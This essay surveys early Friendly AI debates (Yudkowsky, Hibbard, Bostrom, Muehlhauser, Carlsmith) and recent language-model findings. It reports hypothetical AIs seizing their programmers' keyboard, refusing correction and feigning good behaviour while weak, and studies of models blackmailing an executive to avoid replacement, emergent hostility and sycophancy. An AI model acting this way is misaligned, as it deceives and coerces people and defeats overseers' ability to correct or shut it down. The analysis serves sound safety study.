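The hospital AI accepted its correction because it already took the programmer's messages as evidence of what she meant, an assumption somebody had to give it. Yudkowsky admits the difficulty under the heading "An Unfortunate Circularity". The AI believes its programmers' statements because it thinks they are reliable, and it thinks so partly because the programmers told it so.

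He argues that this is not quite circular logic, because the AI can test how reliable the programmers are. If they tell it that curiosity leads to discoveries, it can try being curious and see whether it discovers anything. That works for facts. For statements about Friendliness, the AI can instead look for contradictions in what the programmers say, or compare their statements with what other people say. Either way, it first has to assume that human opinion is the right kind of evidence.

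Nor can the programmers talk an AI out of the opposite assumption, as Yudkowsky concedes. If it thinks they would be equally likely to say something whether or not it was true, then hearing it makes no difference:

posterior odds = prior odds × 1

The same holds when they tell it that they are trustworthy.

A slightly wrong pointer may be worse than none, because it can look right for a long time. "Do what the programmers mean" and "do what arrives from the programmers' keyboard" would produce the same behaviour in almost every test. An AI with the second goal would also accept the correction about patients. But once it was powerful enough, it would have a reason to take over the keyboard and send itself messages it could easily obey.

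Yudkowsky concludes that some circularity may be impossible to remove. The goal system has to judge itself and approve, and he thought that a system designed to examine itself would have no reason to be lenient. But an AI devoted to patents could also examine itself honestly and approve. He accepts that there must be a core, a part that "wants to be Friendly", and claims that an AI with this core can correct any number of surface errors. To find the core, he advises programmers to try to become Friendly themselves, notice what produces their decisions, and put that into the AI. This describes a talent programmers might have, which is far from a method they could follow. The design therefore reduces, perhaps greatly, the number of things programmers must get right at the start, but they must still get some right.

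### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky soon replaced parts of *Creating Friendly AI* and later disowned it. In 2004 he published coherent extrapolated volition, a new account of what Friendliness should mean. In a 2008 blog post, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he could not stand reading his old work. He dated the end of his "folly" to when he understood the general idea of an optimization process, a system that steers the world towards particular outcomes, whether or not it resembles a mind.

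In a later article for the website Arbital on the "problem of fully updated deference", he made an argument that weakens external reference semantics in particular. He was discussing a general type of proposal, in which an AI accepts correction because it is unsure of its own goals. Once the AI has learned everything it thinks its programmers can teach it about those goals, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. This may do no harm if the AI has understood them properly, but if it has misunderstood which evidence counts, as the AI that obeys the keyboard has, it will stop accepting correction while it is still wrong.

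## Whether a superintelligence would share human values

Moravec, Kurzweil and Hall each defended a view that would make a theory of Friendly AI unnecessary, either because superintelligent machines would be good without one or because it did not matter whether they were good. Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that people had to give machines the right values, but he thought a machine could learn them by watching people's faces.

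### Children, cyborgs and machines with a conscience

Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's children. In *Robot* he argued that people should give them every advantage and bow out once they had nothing more to contribute. Parents do not usually think it a disaster that their children will outlive them and hold different opinions. People pass on culture as well as genes, and a machine that learned from people could inherit the culture. If humanity matters for its knowledge and curiosity rather than its biology, the machines would carry on the important part.

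The comparison to children assumes that machines would come to share our values. Children have nearly the same kind of brain as their parents, so they come to care about friendship, fairness and music without anybody programming them to. A machine that cared about none of these would be a descendant only in the sense that people had built it. Moravec relied on a ban as well as goodwill. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, describes the "Exes" of *Robot*, human minds that have moved into machines and compete in space because Earth has banned them. Hibbard thought the ban would ultimately be impossible to enforce.

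In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that AI would reflect our values because it would be us. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect the brain's 100 billion neurons to outside computers, so that people would do more and more of their thinking on hardware. In his view, someone who added a little machine intelligence each year would keep the same memories and aims, and no separate machine would take over.

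One problem with this view is that superintelligence could arrive before people are able to merge with machines. Merging requires the robots and a detailed understanding of the brain. An AI in a data centre requires neither, and the strongest systems of 2026 run in data centres. Hibbard worried instead that people are selfish. He wrote that the highest human IQ is only about twice the average, but the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. People who kept their ordinary brains would be at the mercy of people with enhanced ones.

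Hall argued in *Beyond AI* that a competent machine could acquire a conscience. He held that moral rules evolved because cooperative groups do better than groups whose members cheat, and that over history people have extended cooperation to more and more strangers. A machine that understood this would have reasons to behave well and would lack some of the evolved impulses that make people behave badly.

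A simple game shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a machine and its human partners each gain 3 per round from honest dealing. A cheat gains 5 once, and then only 1 per round because nobody trusts it. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, honesty pays when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5

so a reasonably patient machine will be honest. But suppose the machine is powerful enough to take what it wants, and gets 4 per round after the break. Honesty would then require δ ≥ 2, which is impossible, since δ cannot exceed 1. The argument works between parties that need each other, and a superintelligence might not need people.

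Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a way for machines to earn trust that would strengthen Hall's case among them. An agent that others do not trust might miss out on good deals, so it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partners inspect its code to check. This would make cooperation easier between AIs than between people, but it gives an AI no reason to cooperate with anyone it doesn't need.

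Hall also pointed out that among people "criminality is strongly and negatively correlated with IQ". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reply that this correlation presumably depends on human brains and human societies. For example, intelligent people may commit fewer crimes because they have better jobs and more to lose, a reason that would not apply to a machine.

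### Goals and intelligence as separate axes

The general claim behind this reply, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind with almost any final goal could, in principle, have "more or less any level of intelligence". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A very capable machine could therefore have the only final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

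Bostrom suggests that people find it hard to believe a superintelligence might not share human values because every mind they know well is human. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains would have been hard to tell apart. Even an alien would probably share some of the evolved human motives that, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, an AI would lack.

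He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not share human values. The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and then do it. But if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs do not motivate anybody without some desire, the machine could know all about morality and be unmoved. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them, the machine might never form them, or its mind might contain nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

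He also considers the possibility that there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit called this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine could also fail to recognize moral facts, and so be less than fully rational, but still be very good at achieving its goals.

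Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems right, but it is only about what is possible. He says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy. Nor can we infer from it which goals developers will produce. Bostrom thought a machine with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was plausible for a program written by hand, but it is easier to get today's language models to talk like a person than to make counting sand their only goal.

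Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence, had doubts about separating goals from intelligence. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he said he found the separation useful in his own work, but felt that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's goals, and that a machine with that goal would be acting intelligently in pursuing it. Goertzel admitted that he had no worked-out alternative, so his intuition is weak evidence against the thesis.

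### Hibbard's machines and the smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard made one of the first proposals for how a machine could learn its values. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more complex machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He preferred this to Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligence would look for loopholes in them.

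As a safeguard, he proposed that a machine should love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each and giving most attention where it is most needed. It should not simply maximise average happiness, because it could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He also said that it should have no interests of its own, and that governments should require all these safeguards by regulation.

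Yudkowsky put his objection in several forms over the years, and by 2003 he was arguing that a machine could satisfy such a goal with drugs or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard answered by email that an intelligent mind does more than react to signals. A baby, he wrote, loves its mother because of warmth, milk and smiles, but these simple values grow into a rich attachment as it learns. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

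This describes people well, but Hibbard has a human brain, and he evidently cared about his wife rather than the sound. The question was whether a machine that started with the sound would end up caring about her.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that asked whether a superintelligence built as Hibbard proposed would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

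Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is not the same as sorting them the way somebody wants. A computer can tell that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels, but this comparison doesn't show which picture is a good example of a smile. He often told a story, which he admitted might not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A neural network sorted all the test photographs correctly and then failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

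In *Magical Categories*, a blog post of 2008, Yudkowsky explained the problem with some arithmetic. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are

2^65,536 ≈ 10^19,728

possible pictures. A rule for sorting pictures into smiles and everything else must say yes or no to each of them, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining rules. A million examples would therefore leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) rules, which all agree about the examples and disagree about nearly everything else. Which one the machine learns depends on which kinds of rule its learning method prefers. If it has never seen a molecular smiley face, the examples do not settle whether one counts.

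Hibbard reasonably answered that people also learn from a limited number of examples, yet mostly agree on what counts as a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to sort things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had proposed something similar in a 2004 paper. One part of the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward, while another part learned how to act. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with human agreement, since the machine could earn its reward by building tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

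*Magical Categories* also argued that the plan would fail even if the machine learned exactly what a human smile was. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the plan would seem to be working. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. One commenter added that a machine that foresaw this would have a much stronger reason to behave well at first, to deceive its programmers, because the smiles it got from them would be trivial compared with those it could make later.

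In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his idea was flawed, but for a different reason than Yudkowsky gave. He wrote that the true error was that the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy, even if it recognised human satisfaction perfectly. He said that this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot, and referred readers to a newer design of his.

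Hibbard was right that molecular smiley faces were a poor example, because a superintelligence would probably know that nobody intended them. But knowing this would not give it a reason to care. The error Hibbard conceded also closely resembles the permanent smiles in *Magical Categories*, so by 2012 he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their tone suggests.

### Why a small omission might ruin everything

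Muehlhauser, Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's difficulty was general. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine can be superintelligent whatever its final goal is.
2. People value many different things, and no short formula covers them all.
3. So the machine's builders will probably give it a goal that omits or distorts something people value.
4. A superintelligence will sacrifice any amount of what its goal omits for a small gain in what it includes.
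5. For some of the things people value, losing just one makes the future nearly worthless.
6. Nobody will be able to correct the goal once the machine is powerful.
7. So the future will probably contain very little that people value.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the second step with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom, and few of them look easy to define in code. But the article says that nobody can establish the point for certain without first settling what moral claims mean, since morality might have a simple basis.

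Muehlhauser and Helm test some simple moral theories by imagining a "Golem Genie", an extremely powerful being that takes instructions literally. It tells you it will return in fifty years to enforce one moral theory of your choice throughout the universe. If you ask it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same experience for ever. If you ask it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone.

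A superintelligence built to satisfy people's desires could not satisfy them all, because they are inconsistent and many can be satisfied only at someone else's expense. It might be easier for the machine to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Fixed rules also fail, because they conflict with one another or do not cover every case. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that philosophers have found repugnant consequences in every moral theory so far, and that a superintelligence following such a theory would bring those consequences about. They do not claim to predict what a real machine would do.

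*Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 blog post by Yudkowsky, defended the fifth step with three examples. A mind might have every human value except boredom, and spend eternity replaying the best experience it could find. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were true, and so feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends when it had not. A third might make real discoveries but not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure the third was possible.

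Whether leaving something out is so costly depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of resources among ten things that people value, and that the value of the whole is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts. An even division gives

10 × √10 ≈ 31.6

If the machine's goal omits one of the ten, it divides everything among the other nine:

9 × √(100/9) = 30

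which is a loss of only 5 percent. But if the value of the whole is the product of the ten amounts, giving one of them nothing makes the whole worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples are convincing because consciousness does seem to multiply the value of everything else. It is less clear that music or adventure does.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) examines how close to perfect a future must be to have most of the value of the best possible future. If small flaws greatly reduce a future's value, then many futures that seem wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. The essay grants that this is not intuitively obvious, but rejects the view that a near-best future is an easy target.

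### Three objections

Goertzel gave the argument its best-known nickname, the "Scary Idea", in a 2010 blog post about Yudkowsky's institute. The idea was that anybody who built advanced AI without a proof that it was Friendly would very probably end the human race. He thought this was possible but saw no good argument that it was likely. He said that most possible minds may be indifferent to people, but engineers do not pick minds at random, and they could raise an AI among people and teach it. Human values have also changed greatly over the centuries, and few people think the result is worthless. He wanted researchers to build simpler AIs and learn from them before deciding how dangerous advanced ones would be.

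His point about random minds is a good objection to treating the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. The proposal to learn from simpler AIs is also sensible, but it would not reveal the failure Yudkowsky described, in which a machine behaves well only while it is weak.

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen disputes the first and third steps. He argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left in the universe for them to hold. A superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to work out the details for itself, and Petersen thinks it would do so by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

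He then argues that this search leads towards ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can be copied, split and merged, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant that shares its goals. If the AI expects its successors to respect its goals, it should respect the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. The designers' goals overlap with other people's, again with no sharp line, so the AI will end up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen says that looking for such a goal plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

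The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from an AI's successors to its predecessors. An AI wants its successors to share its goals because that helps achieve its current goals. Obeying its designers helps only if it already wants what they want. People know roughly why they evolved to like sugar and sex, but this has not led them to adopt evolution's "goal" of leaving as many descendants as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and he admits that an AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly would still be a serious danger.

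Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, asks what happens if one takes the fifth step seriously. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he traces the step to a version of Goodhart's law. Two goals can favor the same actions in familiar cases but different ones when something very powerful pushes either goal to an extreme. The argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with the repeated perfect experience, or with pleasant feelings that correspond to nothing real, which are two of Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty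 it.

If any small difference in values is fatal, most people's values are as bad as a paperclip maximiser's from everyone else's point of view. People could not even trust their own future selves after reading a book or falling in love. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. But anyone who thinks that many other people would do a good job with the future has to explain why small differences are disastrous between people and machines but not among people. They might say that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith notes that this is a convenient assumption nobody has defended. He adds that if the differences between people turn out to be harmless, some differences between people and AIs might be too.

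This is the best of the three objections. It shows that the argument needs a measure of when an AI's values are too different from ours, and *Value is Fragile* gives none. It does not show that an AI with badly wrong goals would be safe, and Carlsmith does not claim that it does. The argument also assumes that one mind will control everything and pursue its goal to the extreme, which Hanson and others dispute.

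### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI should act where those wishes agree, rather than on values written down by programmers.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, mistakenly thinking the diamond is there when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but would not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. The AI would apply the same reasoning to harder cases. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky would not count the murder among the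 things Fred really wants.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when an AI extrapolates someone's wishes. "Spread" means the AI cannot predict what the person would want. "Muddle" means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He says the AI should do less as these increase, and should need much less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic, it should stop and ask a programmer or shut itself down.

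In Yudkowsky's account, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Each member of the minority would then count for more than six times as much as each member of the majority. He gives no formula for deciding when this should happen.

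The main difficulty is that people's wishes might not agree, however much they learned. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this type of theory because it avoids having to list human values in advance, but that is an advantage only if the process produces a result. Carlsmith's worry applies here. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator might bring about a good future. The essay concludes that such convergence is unlikely by default, and that trade between people who continue to want different things is more promising.

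The result may also depend on how the AI extrapolates. Making Fred more knowledgeable before making him kinder might produce a different Fred, with different wishes, than making the changes in the opposite order. Yudkowsky says the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish it to, but it needs an initial method for finding out what they would wish, and its programmers have to choose that method. He knew that calling a process an extrapolation does not make it one, since a program with that label could imagine Fred as a potted plant and read meaning into the movement of his leaves.

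He thought it was more urgent to keep any goal at all stable in a machine that rewrites itself, and to make sure that the goal was the intended one. He compared arguing about what the goal should be to planning the victory party before winning the revolution.

### What language models have changed

Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected that specifying human values for a machine would be very hard. Nobody has managed to write them out in code, but language models have learned a good deal about them in training. Hibbard, who thought a machine could learn to recognise what makes people happy, was closer to the truth on this point. A good language model, given a description of Hibbard's machine and asked whether he wanted a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, will answer no and explain why. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues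 had Americans compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy. The study measured what people approve of rather than what is right, but Hibbard hoped a machine could learn to predict approval.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope drew an optimistic conclusion in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argued that people form their values by a process that is not very complicated and not much different in principle from how neural networks learn.

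Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not act on human values just because it understood them. But the early argument also assumed that a machine would understand them only once it was too powerful to correct. Language models understood a great deal while they were still weak, which gives developers a chance to train a model towards values it already represents. That makes the third step of the argument weaker than it was in 2009, though it is still unclear what the training actually rewards.

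In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them to an absurd degree, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. This is the nearest thing so far to a test of Hibbard's plan, because the model was rewarded for users' approval and flattered them even though it could have explained why flattery is bad for people.

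In a more worrying example, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional business, where each could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was going to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway, which shows that a model can recognise a moral rule and still break it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentages do not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

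A model's values can also change in ways its trainers do not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention ethics, but the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave people. This did not happen when the model was trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model apparently inferred from the original examples what sort of character it was supposed to be. It could tell good behaviour from bad both before and after the training, but a few thousand examples changed how it behaved.

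Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, hardly ever used blackmail in scenarios like these. But it also wrote much more often that it seemed to be in a test, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to suspecting a test, it behaved badly somewhat more often.

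## Why the authors wanted attention before the technology existed

In late 2011, Muehlhauser began posting chapters of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* online, asking the public to worry about the goals of superintelligent machines. The most famous AI at the time was IBM's Watson, a program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier that year. He published the book in 2013. He opens it by claiming that machines will surpass human intelligence sometime this century. He says this will be the most important event in history, and that navigating it wisely will be the most important thing people can ever do.

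### The fifteen chapters

The first chapter, *My Own Story*, is autobiography. Muehlhauser was once an evangelical Christian, lost his faith, and started a blog called Common Sense Atheism. He was struck by how confident he had been about things he had no evidence for, so he began studying how people reason badly. In about 2010 this led him to the website Less Wrong, where he read Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine. He writes that it "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. Then he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley to work with the Singularity Institute. He tells readers this because it is some evidence about how far to trust him.

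The next four chapters are about rationality, which Muehlhauser describes in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* as the main reason he takes machine superintelligence seriously. He uses the word to mean following logic and probability theory when deciding what to believe, and decision theory when deciding what to do. He wants readers to agree on these rules first, because otherwise an argument about AI may really be an argument about how people know things. In *Why Spock is Not Rational*, he criticizes the *Star Trek* character for refusing to analyse a giant space amoeba until he has more information. Collecting information takes time, so people sometimes have to act on what they have, including when they are preparing for a machine that nobody can yet describe.

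*The Laws of Thought* introduces the rule that the case for early action depends on: choose the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Muehlhauser imagines a parent with an injured leg who could send a young daughter across a freeway for ice cream. The ice cream is worth 40 units and has a 60 percent chance of arriving. The daughter's death is worth −274,000 and has a 5 percent chance. The total is

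0.6 × 40 + 0.05 × (−274,000) = −13,676

so the parent should not send her. With these values, the trip is worth it only if the chance of her death is below 24 / 274,000, or about 1 in 11,400. The argument for working on AI early has the same form, since an unlikely outcome can settle the question if it is bad enough.

Muehlhauser then says that people follow these rules badly. In the sixth chapter, *Not Built to Think About AI*, he points out that every superhuman AI people have encountered is fictional, so they judge real ones by films, which need a fight that either side could win. He quotes a programmer who told NPR that a real superintelligence would be much worse than *The Terminator*, because everyone would be dead. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, probably because accidents come to mind more easily. Disease actually killed sixteen times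 as many. People are also no more motivated to prevent 100,000 deaths than 100, a bias called scope insensitivity.

Muehlhauser uses these biases mostly to explain why people worry too little about AI, but some of them could make people worry too much. Films about killer robots, for example, make a catastrophe easier to imagine. He also warns that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and his own argument depends on several things happening.

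In most of the next seven chapters, he makes his case about machines. He defines intelligence, argues that there is plenty of room above the human level, and describes human values as complex and fragile. He does not discuss the intelligence explosion until chapter thirteen, where he concludes that people would be like chimpanzees watching humans invent farming and guns, in no position to negotiate.

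*Don't Flinch Away*, another chapter on how to think, comes before that. It tells the story of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who stayed in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he would not believe that the Second World War had ended. Aircraft dropped leaflets, newspapers and letters from relatives, but he always found something suspicious about them. Muehlhauser advises readers to imagine what could go wrong if they came to a false belief. He means the story for readers who find the subject too unpleasant to think about, but it is at least as good a warning to believers, because Onoda was refusing to give up a mission.

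In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser compares humanity's situation to a boulder on a mountain peak that must soon roll down one side or another. The possible outcomes are extinction, a permanent world dictatorship that stops science (which he thinks unlikely), or a controlled intelligence explosion. He wants AI safety research to advance faster than AI capabilities research, which he calls "differential intellectual progress", so that the first superhuman AI is safe. He thinks capabilities research is well ahead. He asks readers to persuade others to take the problem seriously, especially AI researchers, philanthropists and smart young people, and to donate to organizations such as Bostrom's institute and MIRI, which he headed and therefore had an interest in funding.

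The last chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, describes a future in which people could live without pain or ageing, use machines that build goods atom by atom, and live in simulated worlds. A reader on the book's discussion page warned that promising to eliminate suffering is likely to make people fear the project, and suggested promising to eliminate only involuntary suffering.

### The argument in premises

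Muehlhauser and Salamon made the case more carefully in their academic chapter, which defends three claims and then recommends ways to make a controlled explosion more likely. Those recommendations need a further premise, the fourth one here:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
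3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.
4. Work done now can make a controlled explosion more likely.
5. So work done now is extremely valuable.

The first three premises rest on the evidence about timelines, self-improvement and machine goals. The first premise is more modest than Muehlhauser's opening claim in his book that machines "will" surpass people this century, and it fits the record of AI forecasting much better.

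Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, support the fourth premise by pointing out that people will create their own successors and so may be able to influence those successors' goals, a chance chimpanzees did not have. Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk and Opportunity* that nobody can try several intelligence explosions and see which one works best. If the first cannot be undone, people have to finish the safety work before it starts, and they don't know how long that work will take.

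Good's 1970 case for early discussion assumed much less, because he made it even for a machine that was unlikely to arrive soon. It needed only a small probability in place of the first two premises. Good also asked for less. He wanted people to discuss the subject, not change their careers, and a small chance of an enormous loss can easily justify discussion.

### The arithmetic

Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 50 percent, the second 50 percent, and an uncontrolled, disastrous explosion after that 40 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then

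0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%

Suppose also that early work removes one hundredth of this risk, reducing it from 10 to 9.9 percent. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the work saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 8,000,000

lives in expectation. This is an average. There is one chance in a thousand that the work saves everybody, and 999 that it makes no difference.

If the chance of catastrophe is only one in a million, and early work removes only a millionth of it, the result is

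8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.000001 = 0.008

or less than a hundredth of one life. The same argument can thus recommend an enormous effort or none at all, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured.

The results change again if future people count. With 8 billion people who each live 80 years, there are 100 million births a year. If humanity continued like this for another million years, 100 trillion more people would be born. This assumes that nothing else destroys humanity. If each later century instead carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, with about 100 billion births.

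| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Present lives saved | Future lives, if humanity then lasts a million years | Future lives, if the risk stays at 10% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 8 million | 100 billion | 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.008 | 100 | 0.1 |

Counting future people multiplies the result by 12,500 if humanity is safe afterwards, but only by about 12 if it stays in danger. Lasting safety is therefore an important assumption in Muehlhauser's argument. The assumption may be right, because a superintelligence with good goals could protect people from later disasters. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, hoped that it would help remove the long-term danger of nuclear war. But if AI safety gave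 humanity only one safe century among many dangerous ones, most of the increase from counting future people would disappear.

Some philosophers also deny that anybody loses anything if a person never comes to exist. They would ignore the last two columns but could still be impressed by the first row.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The bottom row of the table is hard to take seriously. There, a one-in-a-trillion chance of making any difference is worth 100 lives, and anyone could raise that figure by assuming a longer future. Yudkowsky had called a similar problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people unless they get it. If the number of people is large enough, paying has the higher expected value, however implausible the threat.

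People also can't tell by careful thought whether a strange event has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion, and the difference changes the answer a thousandfold. In the opening chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson makes a similar point about UberTool, his imaginary company. An investor might be tempted to back it even if its chance of success were tiny, because the gains would be so huge, but would still need some reason to think the chance was that large.

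Muehlhauser and Salamon can fairly reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging that they never claimed the probabilities were tiny. They wrote of a "substantial chance" and a "good chance", and on the first row of the table the case does not depend on counting future generations. People who reject the argument because of the resemblance should say which premises they consider that unlikely.

The effect of any one person's work may still be tiny. If 10,000 people together cut a 10 percent risk to 9.9 percent, each of them has on average one chance in ten million of saving the world. That is still an expected 800 lives saved per person, and the calculation is reasonable because the group has a realistic chance of success. Safety inspectors at nuclear power stations are in much the same position, since most of them will never prevent a meltdown.

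Muehlhauser defends the expected utility rule with a theorem that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few simple conditions acts as if they were maximizing expected utility. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. But the theorem is about utility, not numbers of lives, so someone could satisfy all the conditions and still think that a trillion extra lives are less than a thousand times as important as a billion. If there is also an upper limit to how much any outcome matters to them, they can always ignore a small enough probability. The theorem therefore gives less support to the largest numbers in the table than it may appear to.

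### Working on an unknown design

A more practical objection is that nobody in 2012 knew how a superhuman AI would work, so safety research might have been useless. Muehlhauser's examples of open problems show the risk. One was about an AI considering whether to rewrite its own decision-making. The AI might insist on a proof that the new version reasons correctly. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI could then approve only successors that used a weaker system than its own.

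Another problem was that an AI's goal might no longer mean anything if the AI discovered that the things the goal refers to don't exist. Muehlhauser also asked how a machine could learn what people want, and what it should do if nobody has settled which moral theory is right.

The first two problems have not come up in the form Muehlhauser described, because today's language models do not approve their successors by proving theorems, and developers do not write the models' goals as explicit functions over states of the world. But learning what people want became a central part of training. Yudkowsky's abandoned design for a Friendly AI is another warning.

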